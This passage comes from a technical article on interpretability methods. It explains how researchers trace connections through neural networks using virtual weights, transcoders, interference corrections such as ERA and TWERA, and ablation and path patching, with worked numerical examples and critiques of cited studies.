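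Each network received a signal of +1 or −1 for 250 milliseconds, nothing for the next 250 milliseconds, and then a second signal of +1 or −1. It had to output +1 if the two signals matched and −1 if they didn't, so it had to remember the first signal during the gap. The researchers trained 50 networks with each of 0, 1, 5 and 10 channels of random noise. Without noise, 33 of the 50 learned the task within the time allowed, and with ten channels all 50 did.

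Chotibut, Evnin and Horinouchi (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory of Sparse Neuronal Networks with Heterogeneous Timescales*, examined the weights of the trained networks, including some with more noise. The networks had started with dense connections of both kinds. There were about 32,000 possible excitatory connections, and training had removed nearly all of them:

| Noise channels | Excitatory weights left | Average inhibitory weight | Inhibitory-to-inhibitory connections present | Inhibitory-to-excitatory connections present |
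|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | −7.3 | 12.3% | 19.9% |
| 1 | 9.3 | −6.7 | 13.5% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 6.6 | −5.5 | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 6.6 | −4.9 | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| 20 | 31.8 | −4.5 | 10.3% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 72.2 | −5.4 | 10.7% | 20.2% |

The counts and weights are averages over the trained networks, and the average inhibitory weight excludes connections that are zero. In a network trained without noise, the percentages work out to roughly 1,470 inhibitory connections and about nine excitatory ones. Chotibut and colleagues describe the result as an inhibitory core with an excitatory periphery.

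A positive-only trace from a randomly chosen excitatory unit would most likely have no connection to follow. With nine excitatory weights left, at least 151 of the 160 excitatory units have no outgoing connection to any other unit. The networks still do the task, so the feedback that carries the first signal across the gap must run almost entirely through inhibition. Under these constraints, apart from the few remaining excitatory weights, one unit can raise another's activity only by suppressing a unit that inhibits it. This is possible because the sigmoid gives a firing rate of 0.5 at zero input, so units are active by default and there is inhibition to remove.

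The role of the excitatory units is less clear. They receive inhibition but send almost nothing back, so Chotibut and colleagues describe them as largely acting as sinks. The researchers suggest that these units might briefly amplify disturbances, helping the network move from one remembered state to another, but leave the question open. The units can also affect the answer directly, because the output is a weighted sum of all 200 firing rates. The sign constraint applies only to connections between units, so an "excitatory" unit may still lower the output.

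The same pattern may not appear in every network with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. These networks were small and learned one memory task, and a task that doesn't require holding a signal over a gap might preserve more excitation.

Timing also matters in these networks, and the weights between units don't include it. Each unit has its own time constant, between 20 and 125 milliseconds, which sets how quickly its activity fades. Rungratsameetaweemana and colleagues found no significant differences in excitatory or inhibitory weights between networks trained at different noise levels. But the inhibitory units of networks trained with noise were much slower, and those networks could remember the first signal for longer. When the researchers raised all the time constants to the maximum in one network trained without noise, without changing the weights, it became significantly worse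 at the task. It also did worse when they slowed only the inhibitory units.

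## Tracing weights through a transformer

In InceptionV1, training sets a weight for each pair of connected neurons, and a researcher can follow these weights directly. A transformer has no such weights between its neurons. They are in multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and each one only takes input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. To trace a connection between two neurons, a researcher first has to calculate its strength.

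### Virtual weights

A language model keeps a separate residual stream for each token. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers the model has learned for that token. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a logit for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information to each other through it.

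Each neuron therefore has two vectors of weights. The dot product of its input vector with the residual stream gives the neuron's input, and the neuron adds its output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Through the stream, neuron A contributes this much to the input of a later neuron B at the same token:

activation of A × (output vector of A · input vector of B)

The dot product in brackets is the virtual weight from A to B. Suppose that the stream has three dimensions, A's output vector is (2, 1, −1) and B's input vector is (1, 0.5, 1). The virtual weight is

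(2 × 1) + (1 × 0.5) + (−1 × 1) = 1.5

and we can use it in the same way as an ordinary weight of 1.5. Multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of another gives all the virtual weights between them at once.

A single entry in an output vector means little, because we could apply the same rotation to every vector that interacts with the residual stream without changing what the model does. The rotation would change the entries but not the dot products, so virtual weights don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

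Positive-only tracing can use virtual weights in place of ordinary ones, but the lists of receivers are much longer. What a neuron adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a neuron in layer 10 of a 50-layer model has a virtual weight to every neuron in the 40 layers after it. Neurons also far outnumber the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. So many vectors can't all be perpendicular, so most pairs of neurons have some virtual weight whether or not the connection is useful.

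### What attention and normalisation add

A virtual weight connects two neurons at the same token. Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head takes information from the stream at an earlier token, multiplies it by a fixed matrix (the OV matrix), and adds the result to the stream at a later token. A neuron at the earlier token can therefore affect one at the later token through the head, with a strength of

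attention × (input vector of B · OV matrix × output vector of A)

The part in brackets is another virtual weight, but the amount of attention depends on the text. If this weight is 2 and the head gives the earlier token 90% of its attention, each unit of A's activation adds 1.8 to B's input. With 1% attention, each unit adds only 0.02.

These weights don't explain why the head attends where it does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Because the paper's method takes attention as given, it shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show the more interesting step, in which a head attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

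Normalisation is a further complication. Before each layer uses the stream, most transformers apply LayerNorm or a close relative:

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. We can fold everything except the division by σ into the neighbouring weights. The division scales all contributions at a token by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their signs or their ranking for a given receiver. But σ depends on everything in the stream, so a neuron that makes the stream's vector longer weakens every other contribution, even to neurons with which it has no virtual weight.

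### Neurons that act through normalisation

Some neurons seem to work mainly in this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 model that had one of the largest output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling, because training penalised large weights and a last-layer neuron can only affect the logits. Raising its activation greatly increased σ and made the model less certain, but mostly did not change the ranking of possible next tokens.

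For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and normalisation divides the vector by its length. The logit for "yes" is the first number of the normalised vector, and the logit for "no" is its negative. If the stream is (3, 0), its length is 3, so the logits are 1 and −1 and the probability of "yes" is 88%. If a neuron then adds (0, 4), the vector becomes (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the logits become 0.6 and −0.6. The probability of "yes" falls to 77%, although the neuron's virtual weights to both answers are 0.

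Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this explanation by ablation. They set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with σ free to change and once with it held fixed. In GPT-2 Small, the two results differed substantially for six of these "entropy neurons", and in some cases holding σ fixed removed most of the effect. The results did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons. Stolfo and colleagues also found that the model's 768-dimensional stream contains about a dozen directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B.

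Ranking last-layer neurons by their virtual weights to the output will miss entropy neurons. We can still find them from the weights by looking for large output vectors that lie mostly in the ignored directions. Stolfo and colleagues measured the share of each neuron's output vector in these directions and found that the neurons with the largest shares also acted most through normalisation.

Later work supports this account. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the division by σ from GPT-2 models, one layer at a time, while training them a little further. The models' loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.1 on one filtered dataset, and their entropy neurons became inactive. The change also made direct effects easier to calculate. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimating an attention head's direct effect on the correct answer with σ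 held fixed gave an average error of 49% of the typical effect, but the error was zero once the division was removed.

Researchers are still working out what else these neurons do. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds sparse autoencoder features that use the same ignored directions. Some of these features shift the model's certainty much more than random ones do. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons help control when a model copies from its context.

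### Transcoders

Virtual weights between neurons are hard to interpret if the neurons are polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders provide clearer features, but connections between these features are hard to trace through an MLP layer. Each feature combines many neurons, and which of those neurons are active depends on the input. The strength of the connection between a feature before the layer and one after it therefore varies with the input.

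Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the layer itself. A transcoder is a wider layer that learns to produce the same output as the original from the same input, using only a few active features at a time:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the original layer and z is the list of feature activations. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the original layer's, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

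A transcoder feature works like a neuron. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines when it activates, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the stream. The contribution of one feature to a later one at the same token is then

activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the first factor depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues use this product to trace circuits backwards. They start from a feature on a particular input, keep the earlier features that contribute most, and repeat from those. By itself, the virtual weight shows which other features could activate the same target on other inputs, which an experiment on a single input can't show.

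They also compute the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "kowski", "zyk" and "chenko", which suggests the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames. Lists like this come from the weights alone, so they can mislead in the same way as the list that started with "Penh" and "Gaulle".

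Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To get the virtual weight between two features, they add up the source's decoder vectors for the layers before the target and take the dot product of the sum with the target's encoder vector. Cross-layer transcoders shorten many paths. On an analogy puzzle about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version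 reduced to features in the first layer.

The shorter path is easier to follow, but it may not match what the model does. If the original model passes the information back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features over several layers, the cross-layer version hides this. Every trace through a transcoder describes the replacement, which can differ from the original in other ways too. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with its MLP layers replaced, it agreed with the original's most likely next token on only about half of a set of test prompts. (Researchers outside the company can try the approach on small open models with the tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).)

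### Interference between features

Clear features don't guarantee meaningful weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study small networks that squeeze many features into a few dimensions and then try to recover them. In one arrangement that such networks can learn, five features share a plane and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Ideally, each feature would connect only to its own copy in the output. But the virtual weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them:

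| Connection | Angle | Virtual weight | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| to its own copy | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| to each of the two nearest features | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| to each of the two farthest features | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

A positive-only trace from any of these features would list three receivers, two of them only because the features are crowded into a plane. The weights to those two are interference weights, and they needn't do much harm. With a bias of −0.31 on each output, a feature with an activation of 1 raises its neighbours' inputs only to zero, so they stay off unless something else is also active.

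A cutoff would remove the interference in this example because the real weight is the largest positive one, but that doesn't work in general. In a network with more complicated connections between its 128 features, represented in 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. In a simpler network, comparing the weights with those of a second copy trained from a different random start separated the two kinds fairly well, because the real weights were similar in both copies and the interference weights were not. Olah, Turner and Conerly present all of this as preliminary.

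Ameisen and colleagues saw what looks like the same problem in their 18-layer model. They took a feature that makes the model name a game and sorted its connections by virtual weight. Many of the strongest led to features with no clear relation to games. Features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight, so Ameisen and colleagues tried correcting each weight by how often and how strongly its two features are active together. Their first correction is the expected residual attribution (ERA), a measure that Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

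ERA = E[aᵢ × 1(aⱼ > 0)] × Vᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, and E is the average over many tokens. The term 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often harder to interpret, so the second correction, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

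TWERA = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

Suppose that feature i has a virtual weight of 3 to feature j and 0.5 to feature k, and that we have four tokens:

| Token | Activation of i | Activation of j | Activation of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| second | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| third | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| fourth | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Features i and j are never active together, so both corrected weights from i to j are 0. For k, the average in the ERA formula is (2 + 4) / 4 = 1.5, which gives an ERA of 0.75. The average product of i's and k's activations is (6 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 and k's average activation is 1, so TWERA is 1.25. Feature j is therefore the main receiver by virtual weight, but k is the only receiver after either correction.

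For the game feature, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some connections with tiny virtual weights also ranked near the top because their features are often active together, so their ranking reflects the activations more than the weights.

Inhibition is a more serious problem for both corrections. If the weight from i to j were −3 instead of 3, it might be why j is silent whenever i is active, but ERA and TWERA would still be 0. Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of inhibition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people suppress features that make the model say it can't answer. A trace corrected by co-activation would tend to drop such connections.

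Restricting the trace to a narrow task is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues gave models every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least 10 of these 10,000 prompts. Most of the virtual weights between the remaining features then made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for answers ending in 5.

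### Every weight in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) directly measure whether a particular large weight is interference, using a transformer small enough to study in full. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, with 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation, so the virtual weights are exact.

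The researchers replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added its errors back as a separate correction. They then calculated every virtual weight between the model's inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), features and output logits. There are six kinds:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| input to logit | 21.0 million |
| input to feature | 21.0 million |
| feature to logit | 16.8 million |
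| input to logit through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| input to feature through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| pair of inputs that determines a head's attention | 104.9 million |

That makes about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count. In the original model, these connections share the 256 dimensions of the stream, so training couldn't set each one separately.

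Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w into the logit of token j, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's output with and without the weight. A large weight can be ineffective if its target is never a plausible next token. For instance, take a source with an activation of 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 30% scores ½ × 4 × 0.21 = 0.42, while a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.01% scores about 0.0008. The larger weight is about 500 times less effective.

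A weight's helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when the researchers remove it. A rise in loss means the weight was helping the model predict the next token, and a fall means it was harmful. The researchers used an exact formula to calculate helpfulness with little computation for weights into the logits. Most other weights require far more computation, so they estimated helpfulness only for samples of those.

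### A large weight that only does harm

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because "utions" is never correct there, this positive weight can only take probability away from the right answer. The effect is small because other paths through the model suppress "utions". The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN".

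Someone who traced the strongest positive weight from "IN" would therefore start with a connection whose removal would improve the model. Sorting by effectiveness fixes this. It puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top receivers are also plausible continuations in capital letters. A better set of features wouldn't fix the problem, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

Ranking weights by size works poorly here, partly because their sizes vary much less than their effectiveness. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is about 10,000 times lower than the highest.

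But the largest weights are sometimes the useful ones to trace. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of European words. All of these weights make sense, and the large positive ones are also helpful, so tracing only positive weights would work well from this feature.

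Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights lead to Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones. Ranking by effectiveness is therefore better than ranking by size, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a connection is useful.

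### A feature explained by its negative weights

Positive-only tracing does worst on a feature that activates at line breaks in code, mostly inside repeated declarations in languages such as Java. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, so positive weights alone would suggest that it detects where a token is. The line break itself has a small positive weight, and the strongest negative weights come from spaces and other whitespace.

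The position weights matter little. Positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Together they never supply more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to activate.

Most of the input comes through attention to earlier pieces of code, such as "public" or a closing bracket. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar amounts of it, so this input only indicates that the text is code. The negative weights then keep the feature off at whitespace that isn't a line break. With made-up numbers, suppose that the feature needs an input of 4:

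| Current token | Input through attention | Direct weight from the token | Total | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line break | 5 | +0.2 | 5.2 | yes |
| space | 5 | −3 | 2 | no |

Without the weight of −3, the feature would also activate at the space. ERA and TWERA would give this weight a score of 0, because the feature is never active when the current token is a space. Turner and colleagues instead calculate what the feature's activation would be without the weight, so their measure can detect inhibition. In their results, the negative whitespace weights and the weight from the line break were the most effective and most helpful.

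### How many connections are left

Turner and colleagues then tested the ranking on the whole model. They removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used for the scores:

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats, and guessing evenly among all tokens would give 8.32. Removing weights by size rather than effectiveness did far more damage at every level. This is strong evidence that effectiveness is better than size for deciding which connections to keep, at least in this model. But removing 99% of the weights, which would leave about as many as the original model has parameters, seriously damaged performance.

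The ranking is most reliable at the top. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness. A short trace that follows only the most effective connections should therefore mostly avoid interference, while a longer list will include some.

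Unlike raw weights, these rankings require a sample of inputs, and the effectiveness scores used about 537 million tokens of training text. The method also takes a lot of compute, and Turner and colleagues say it doesn't scale well to connections between internal components in the largest models. For those connections, they think measures that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA, are worth developing further.

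Removing interference did not leave the sparse model the researchers had hoped for, one whose connections people could read directly. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Some of these estimates are too uncertain to count, but the researchers conclude that tens of percent of all the weights are helpful, so the model is still dense in this basis (the tokens, positions and features between which they measured the connections). Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample would take only 2.4% of the weights, but keeping 99% would take 13.6%.

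Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring individual weights would help much. They think a different basis is more promising, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, so that one connection could replace many. In the current basis, removing 85% of the virtual weights in a single-layer language model still leaves about 50 million to interpret.

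## How ablation tests a traced pathway

Turner and colleagues used ablation when they removed virtual weights and measured the loss. Researchers can test a traced pathway the same way, removing one neuron or one connection at a time. Because ablation involves running the network, the result reflects thresholds and inhibition. But it also depends on the input and on what the researcher puts in place of the removed part.

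### What to put in a neuron's place

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on one other input, ideally one that differs only in the detail under study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. It also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms performance least.

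*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zeroing a neuron that is always on at the same level could ruin the network's output, but replacing its activation with the mean changes nothing.

The choice matters a great deal in the small network. At a = 1, y is 0.2. The only other input is a = 0, so each mean is an average over the two inputs, and resampling uses the value at a = 0. Replacing one neuron at a time changes y by these amounts:

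| Neuron | Activation at a = 1 | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Set to its value at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| b | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three kinds of ablation expose the false path through d, which the positive-only trace ranked first.

The real path, through c, is easier to miss. At a = 1, c is already off, so zeroing it has no effect, and we might conclude that it doesn't matter. Zeroing c at a = 0 would raise y from −2 to 0. An ablation test for disinhibition therefore has to include inputs that activate the inhibitor, or replace the inhibitor's activation with its value on such an input.

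Setting a to its mean is even more misleading. The network never receives an input of 0.5, and c reaches zero at that value, so c stays off and y falls by only 0.1. A common objection to ablation is that it can put a network into a state no real input produces, as it does here. Resampling gives the most useful result in this case because it recovers the contributions found earlier by comparing the two runs.

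In larger networks, the ranking of components sometimes changes less between ablation methods than the size of their effects does. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared the effects of 24 groups of components in GPT-2 Small on factual recall. The first MLP layer ranked highest under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in values from another input, but the estimated effects differed in size.

### Keeping the pathway and replacing everything else

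When researchers test whether a pathway is sufficient by keeping it and ablating everything else, they often express the result as a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of two answers. The three terms are the values of m with only the circuit intact, with everything ablated, and with nothing ablated. A score of 1, or 100%, means the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.

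We can use y as the measure and score the middle neurons of the small network at a = 1:

| Neurons kept | Others set to zero | Others set to their means |
|---|---|---|
| b and d (the traced pathway) | 100% | 9% |
| c | 0% | 91% |

Zero ablation gives the wrong pathway a perfect score because it holds c at zero, the value required for y to be high. This reproduces the effect of the disinhibition even though the traced pathway doesn't include it. Ablating with values from a = 0 gives the same percentages as ablating with means.

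*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found a similar problem in language models. When the researchers kept only a circuit and set the rest of the network to zero, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases, but when they resampled the rest instead, it stayed the same in only 3%. According to the paper, zeroing also deletes components that oppose the answer, so the answer's logit can be higher than in the intact model. A high faithfulness score under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence, especially if the tracer has already dropped inhibition from the pathway.

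### Replacing one connection

Ablating a neuron changes everything that it sends out. Path patching changes what one neuron sends to one receiver:

1. Run the network on the original input and save every activation.
2. Run it on another input and save the sender's activation.
3. Recompute the receiver on the original input, using the sender's value from the other input and leaving the receiver's other inputs alone.
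4. Finish the run with the receiver's new activation and measure the change in the output.

In the small network, replacing a by 0 only in the input to b changes y by −0.2. The same replacement changes y by −2.0 for c and by 0 for d. These changes match the resampling results because a is the only input to b, c and d. If another neuron also fed c, resampling c would change the contributions of both a and that neuron, while path patching would change only a's.

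In a transformer, we subtract the sender's original contribution and add the replacement only in the copy of the residual stream that the receiver reads. Other components still read the original stream. To test a longer path, we repeat this at each step.

Testing a pathway by ablation takes many runs. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the number of evaluations needed to remove attention heads one by one is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. For the language model BERT, this is 144 evaluations, plus a run with nothing removed. There are far more connections than components, and each connection needs its own forward pass on each input.

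### Estimating the effect from gradients

A gradient can estimate the effect of ablating every neuron from one forward and one backward pass:

estimated change = (replacement value − activation) × gradient

In the small network, the replacement value for c from the other input is 1, so the estimate is (1 − 0) × −2 = −2.0, which is exactly right. The gradient at a = 1 does not capture the disinhibition, so the estimate for a is (0 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.2, while the true change is −2.2.

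Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With ten steps at a = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the gradient is 4.2 at the first four steps, where c is active, and 0.2 at the other six. The average is 1.8, so the estimate is −1.8. More steps would bring the estimate closer to −2.2 but would require more passes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a cheaper alternative, RelP. It fixes each non-linear part of the model at its current setting on the input, including the attention pattern and the division in the normalisation, and takes the gradient of the resulting linear model. This needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their set-up. (In a ReLU network, fixing the gates gives the ordinary gradient, so RelP would also estimate −0.2 for a.)

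Arora and colleagues used these scores to find circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested them on 40 new pairs by setting all other neurons to their mean activations. They ran this test on the original model, so an error in the linear approximation could lead to a poor choice of neurons but not inflate the test result.

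About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them did almost as much damage as removing every neuron. This circuit was about as small as one made of sparse autoencoder features, which is good evidence that neurons can be a workable starting point for tracing even in a modern model. With integrated gradients, it took more neurons to do as well.

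They then scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, up to 500,000 per example. Path patching would need a forward pass for each connection. They compared direct effects, which exclude any influence through neurons in between, with total effects, which include it. Choosing connections by direct effect worked better and reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. They ranked connections by magnitude, so strong inhibitory ones could stay in the circuit.

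A case study on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" gave a more readable circuit. The method found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. For five of the groups, multiplying the activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions tested, changing a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

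This circuit has some of the same gaps as positive-only tracing. It includes only neurons with sufficiently positive scores, so it leaves out neurons that suppress the answers. Each score is a gradient multiplied by the neuron's activation, so an inhibitor that the input has switched off, like c at a = 1, scores zero.

### What "inhibitory" means in a map made by ablation

Ablation can also build a map directly, without weights. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) does this for Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov set each of 120 sparse autoencoder features, 30 in each of four layers, to zero and measured how every feature in later layers changed, using 200 cells from the K562 cancer cell line. Kendiukhov counted two features as connected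 if the change averaged more than half its standard deviation and had the same direction in over 70% of cells.

The map of Geneformer has 52,116 connections, and the paper calls 80.1% of them inhibitory, compared with 65.5% in scGPT. The exact total for Geneformer is unclear because the paper's counts for the four layers add up to about 165,000.

"Inhibitory" here means that the later feature became less active after the earlier one was gone. The earlier feature had therefore been supporting it, which is the opposite of what the word means for a weight. Zeroing a in the small network at a = 1 shows the difference:

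| Receiver | Weight from a | Change in the receiver | Kendiukhov's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | +0.5 | −0.5 | inhibitory |
| c | −2 | +1 | excitatory |
| d | +3 | 0 | no connection |

The result therefore suggests that most of the measured influences are supportive, although they may involve any number of negative weights. It is not evidence that inhibition dominates these models. The signs are also somewhat uncertain because each autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at a position. A feature can disappear because another displaced it, or appear because another dropped out.

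The map also depends heavily on the cells. Kendiukhov traced 90 features with the same model and autoencoders on K562 cells and on a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of connections fell from 8,298 to 5,098, and the inhibitory share rose from 79.9% to 89.4%. One connection between two DNA damage response features kept its direction but weakened from −3.84 to −1.30 standard deviations. Because the model's weights don't change with the input, a map based on weights alone would be identical for both sets of cells, even if the model used different connections for each.

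Ablation shows what causes what inside the model, which may differ from what happens in a cell. Kendiukhov compared the map with an experiment that reduced the activity of individual genes in real cells. The map predicted the direction of change correctly 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

He also checked the map against a list of features that tend to be active together, and 91% to 95% of the affected features were on the list. A random choice of features would have matched about as well, because the list contained 89% to 95% of all the features in each layer.

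Kendiukhov also made the larger map described earlier, in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, by removing every regularly active feature in one layer of Geneformer. This took 17.7 hours on a laptop because he saved the results of the unmodified runs. Recomputing them would have taken about 20 days. The number of connections fell with distance, from about 695,000 in the next layer to 256,000 in the last. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no biological label, so a study starting only from labelled features would have missed them.

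The map is broad but less precise than its size suggests. The 27-fold increase in connections is an uneven comparison because the smaller map came from 120 features in four layers. The new map used only 20 cells per feature. About 4% of features whose changes are normally distributed around zero would pass the size threshold by chance, before applying the requirement for a consistent direction. The average feature connected to about 2.5% of the features in the three later layers, so some of the weaker connections may be noise.

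### Removing several neurons together

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* was an early attempt to compare ablation with the structure of the weights. The researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits and removed the 20 neurons of its first hidden layer one at a time. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points when they removed one neuron and by 1.4 when they removed another. They then measured how far each neuron's incoming weights had moved from their initial random distribution. Removing neurons whose weights had changed more generally reduced accuracy more. The researchers checked this pattern on 400 neurons from 20 further networks.

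But this measure ignores where a neuron's output goes, so it can't tell us whether following strong outgoing weights leads to the right receivers.

The same study removed neurons in pairs, and some pairs did more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. In one case, the network misread more than half of the sixes only when both neurons were missing. Each neuron could apparently do the other's work. The exhaustive Geneformer study, by contrast, calls features redundant when removing them together has *less* effect than the sum. That pattern can also mean that both features are necessary steps in one pathway, since breaking it a second time does no further harm:

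| Arrangement | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Geneformer study removed eight sets of three related features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, so some may have been successive steps in a circuit. When the three features came from the same biological pathway, their combined effect averaged 0.59 of the sum of their separate effects, compared with 0.74 for two features in earlier work. These ratios are not good evidence of redundancy, because the study measures effects in standard deviations, and combining effects increases their spread as well as their average. If the effects were equal, added up without overlap and varied independently between cells, the ratios would be similar, at 1/√3 (0.58) for three features and 1/√2 (0.71) for two.

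When either of two neurons is enough to produce a behavior, ablating the neurons in a traced pathway one at a time would make the whole pathway look unimportant. Ablating them as a group avoids this if the group includes both neurons.

### When later layers compensate

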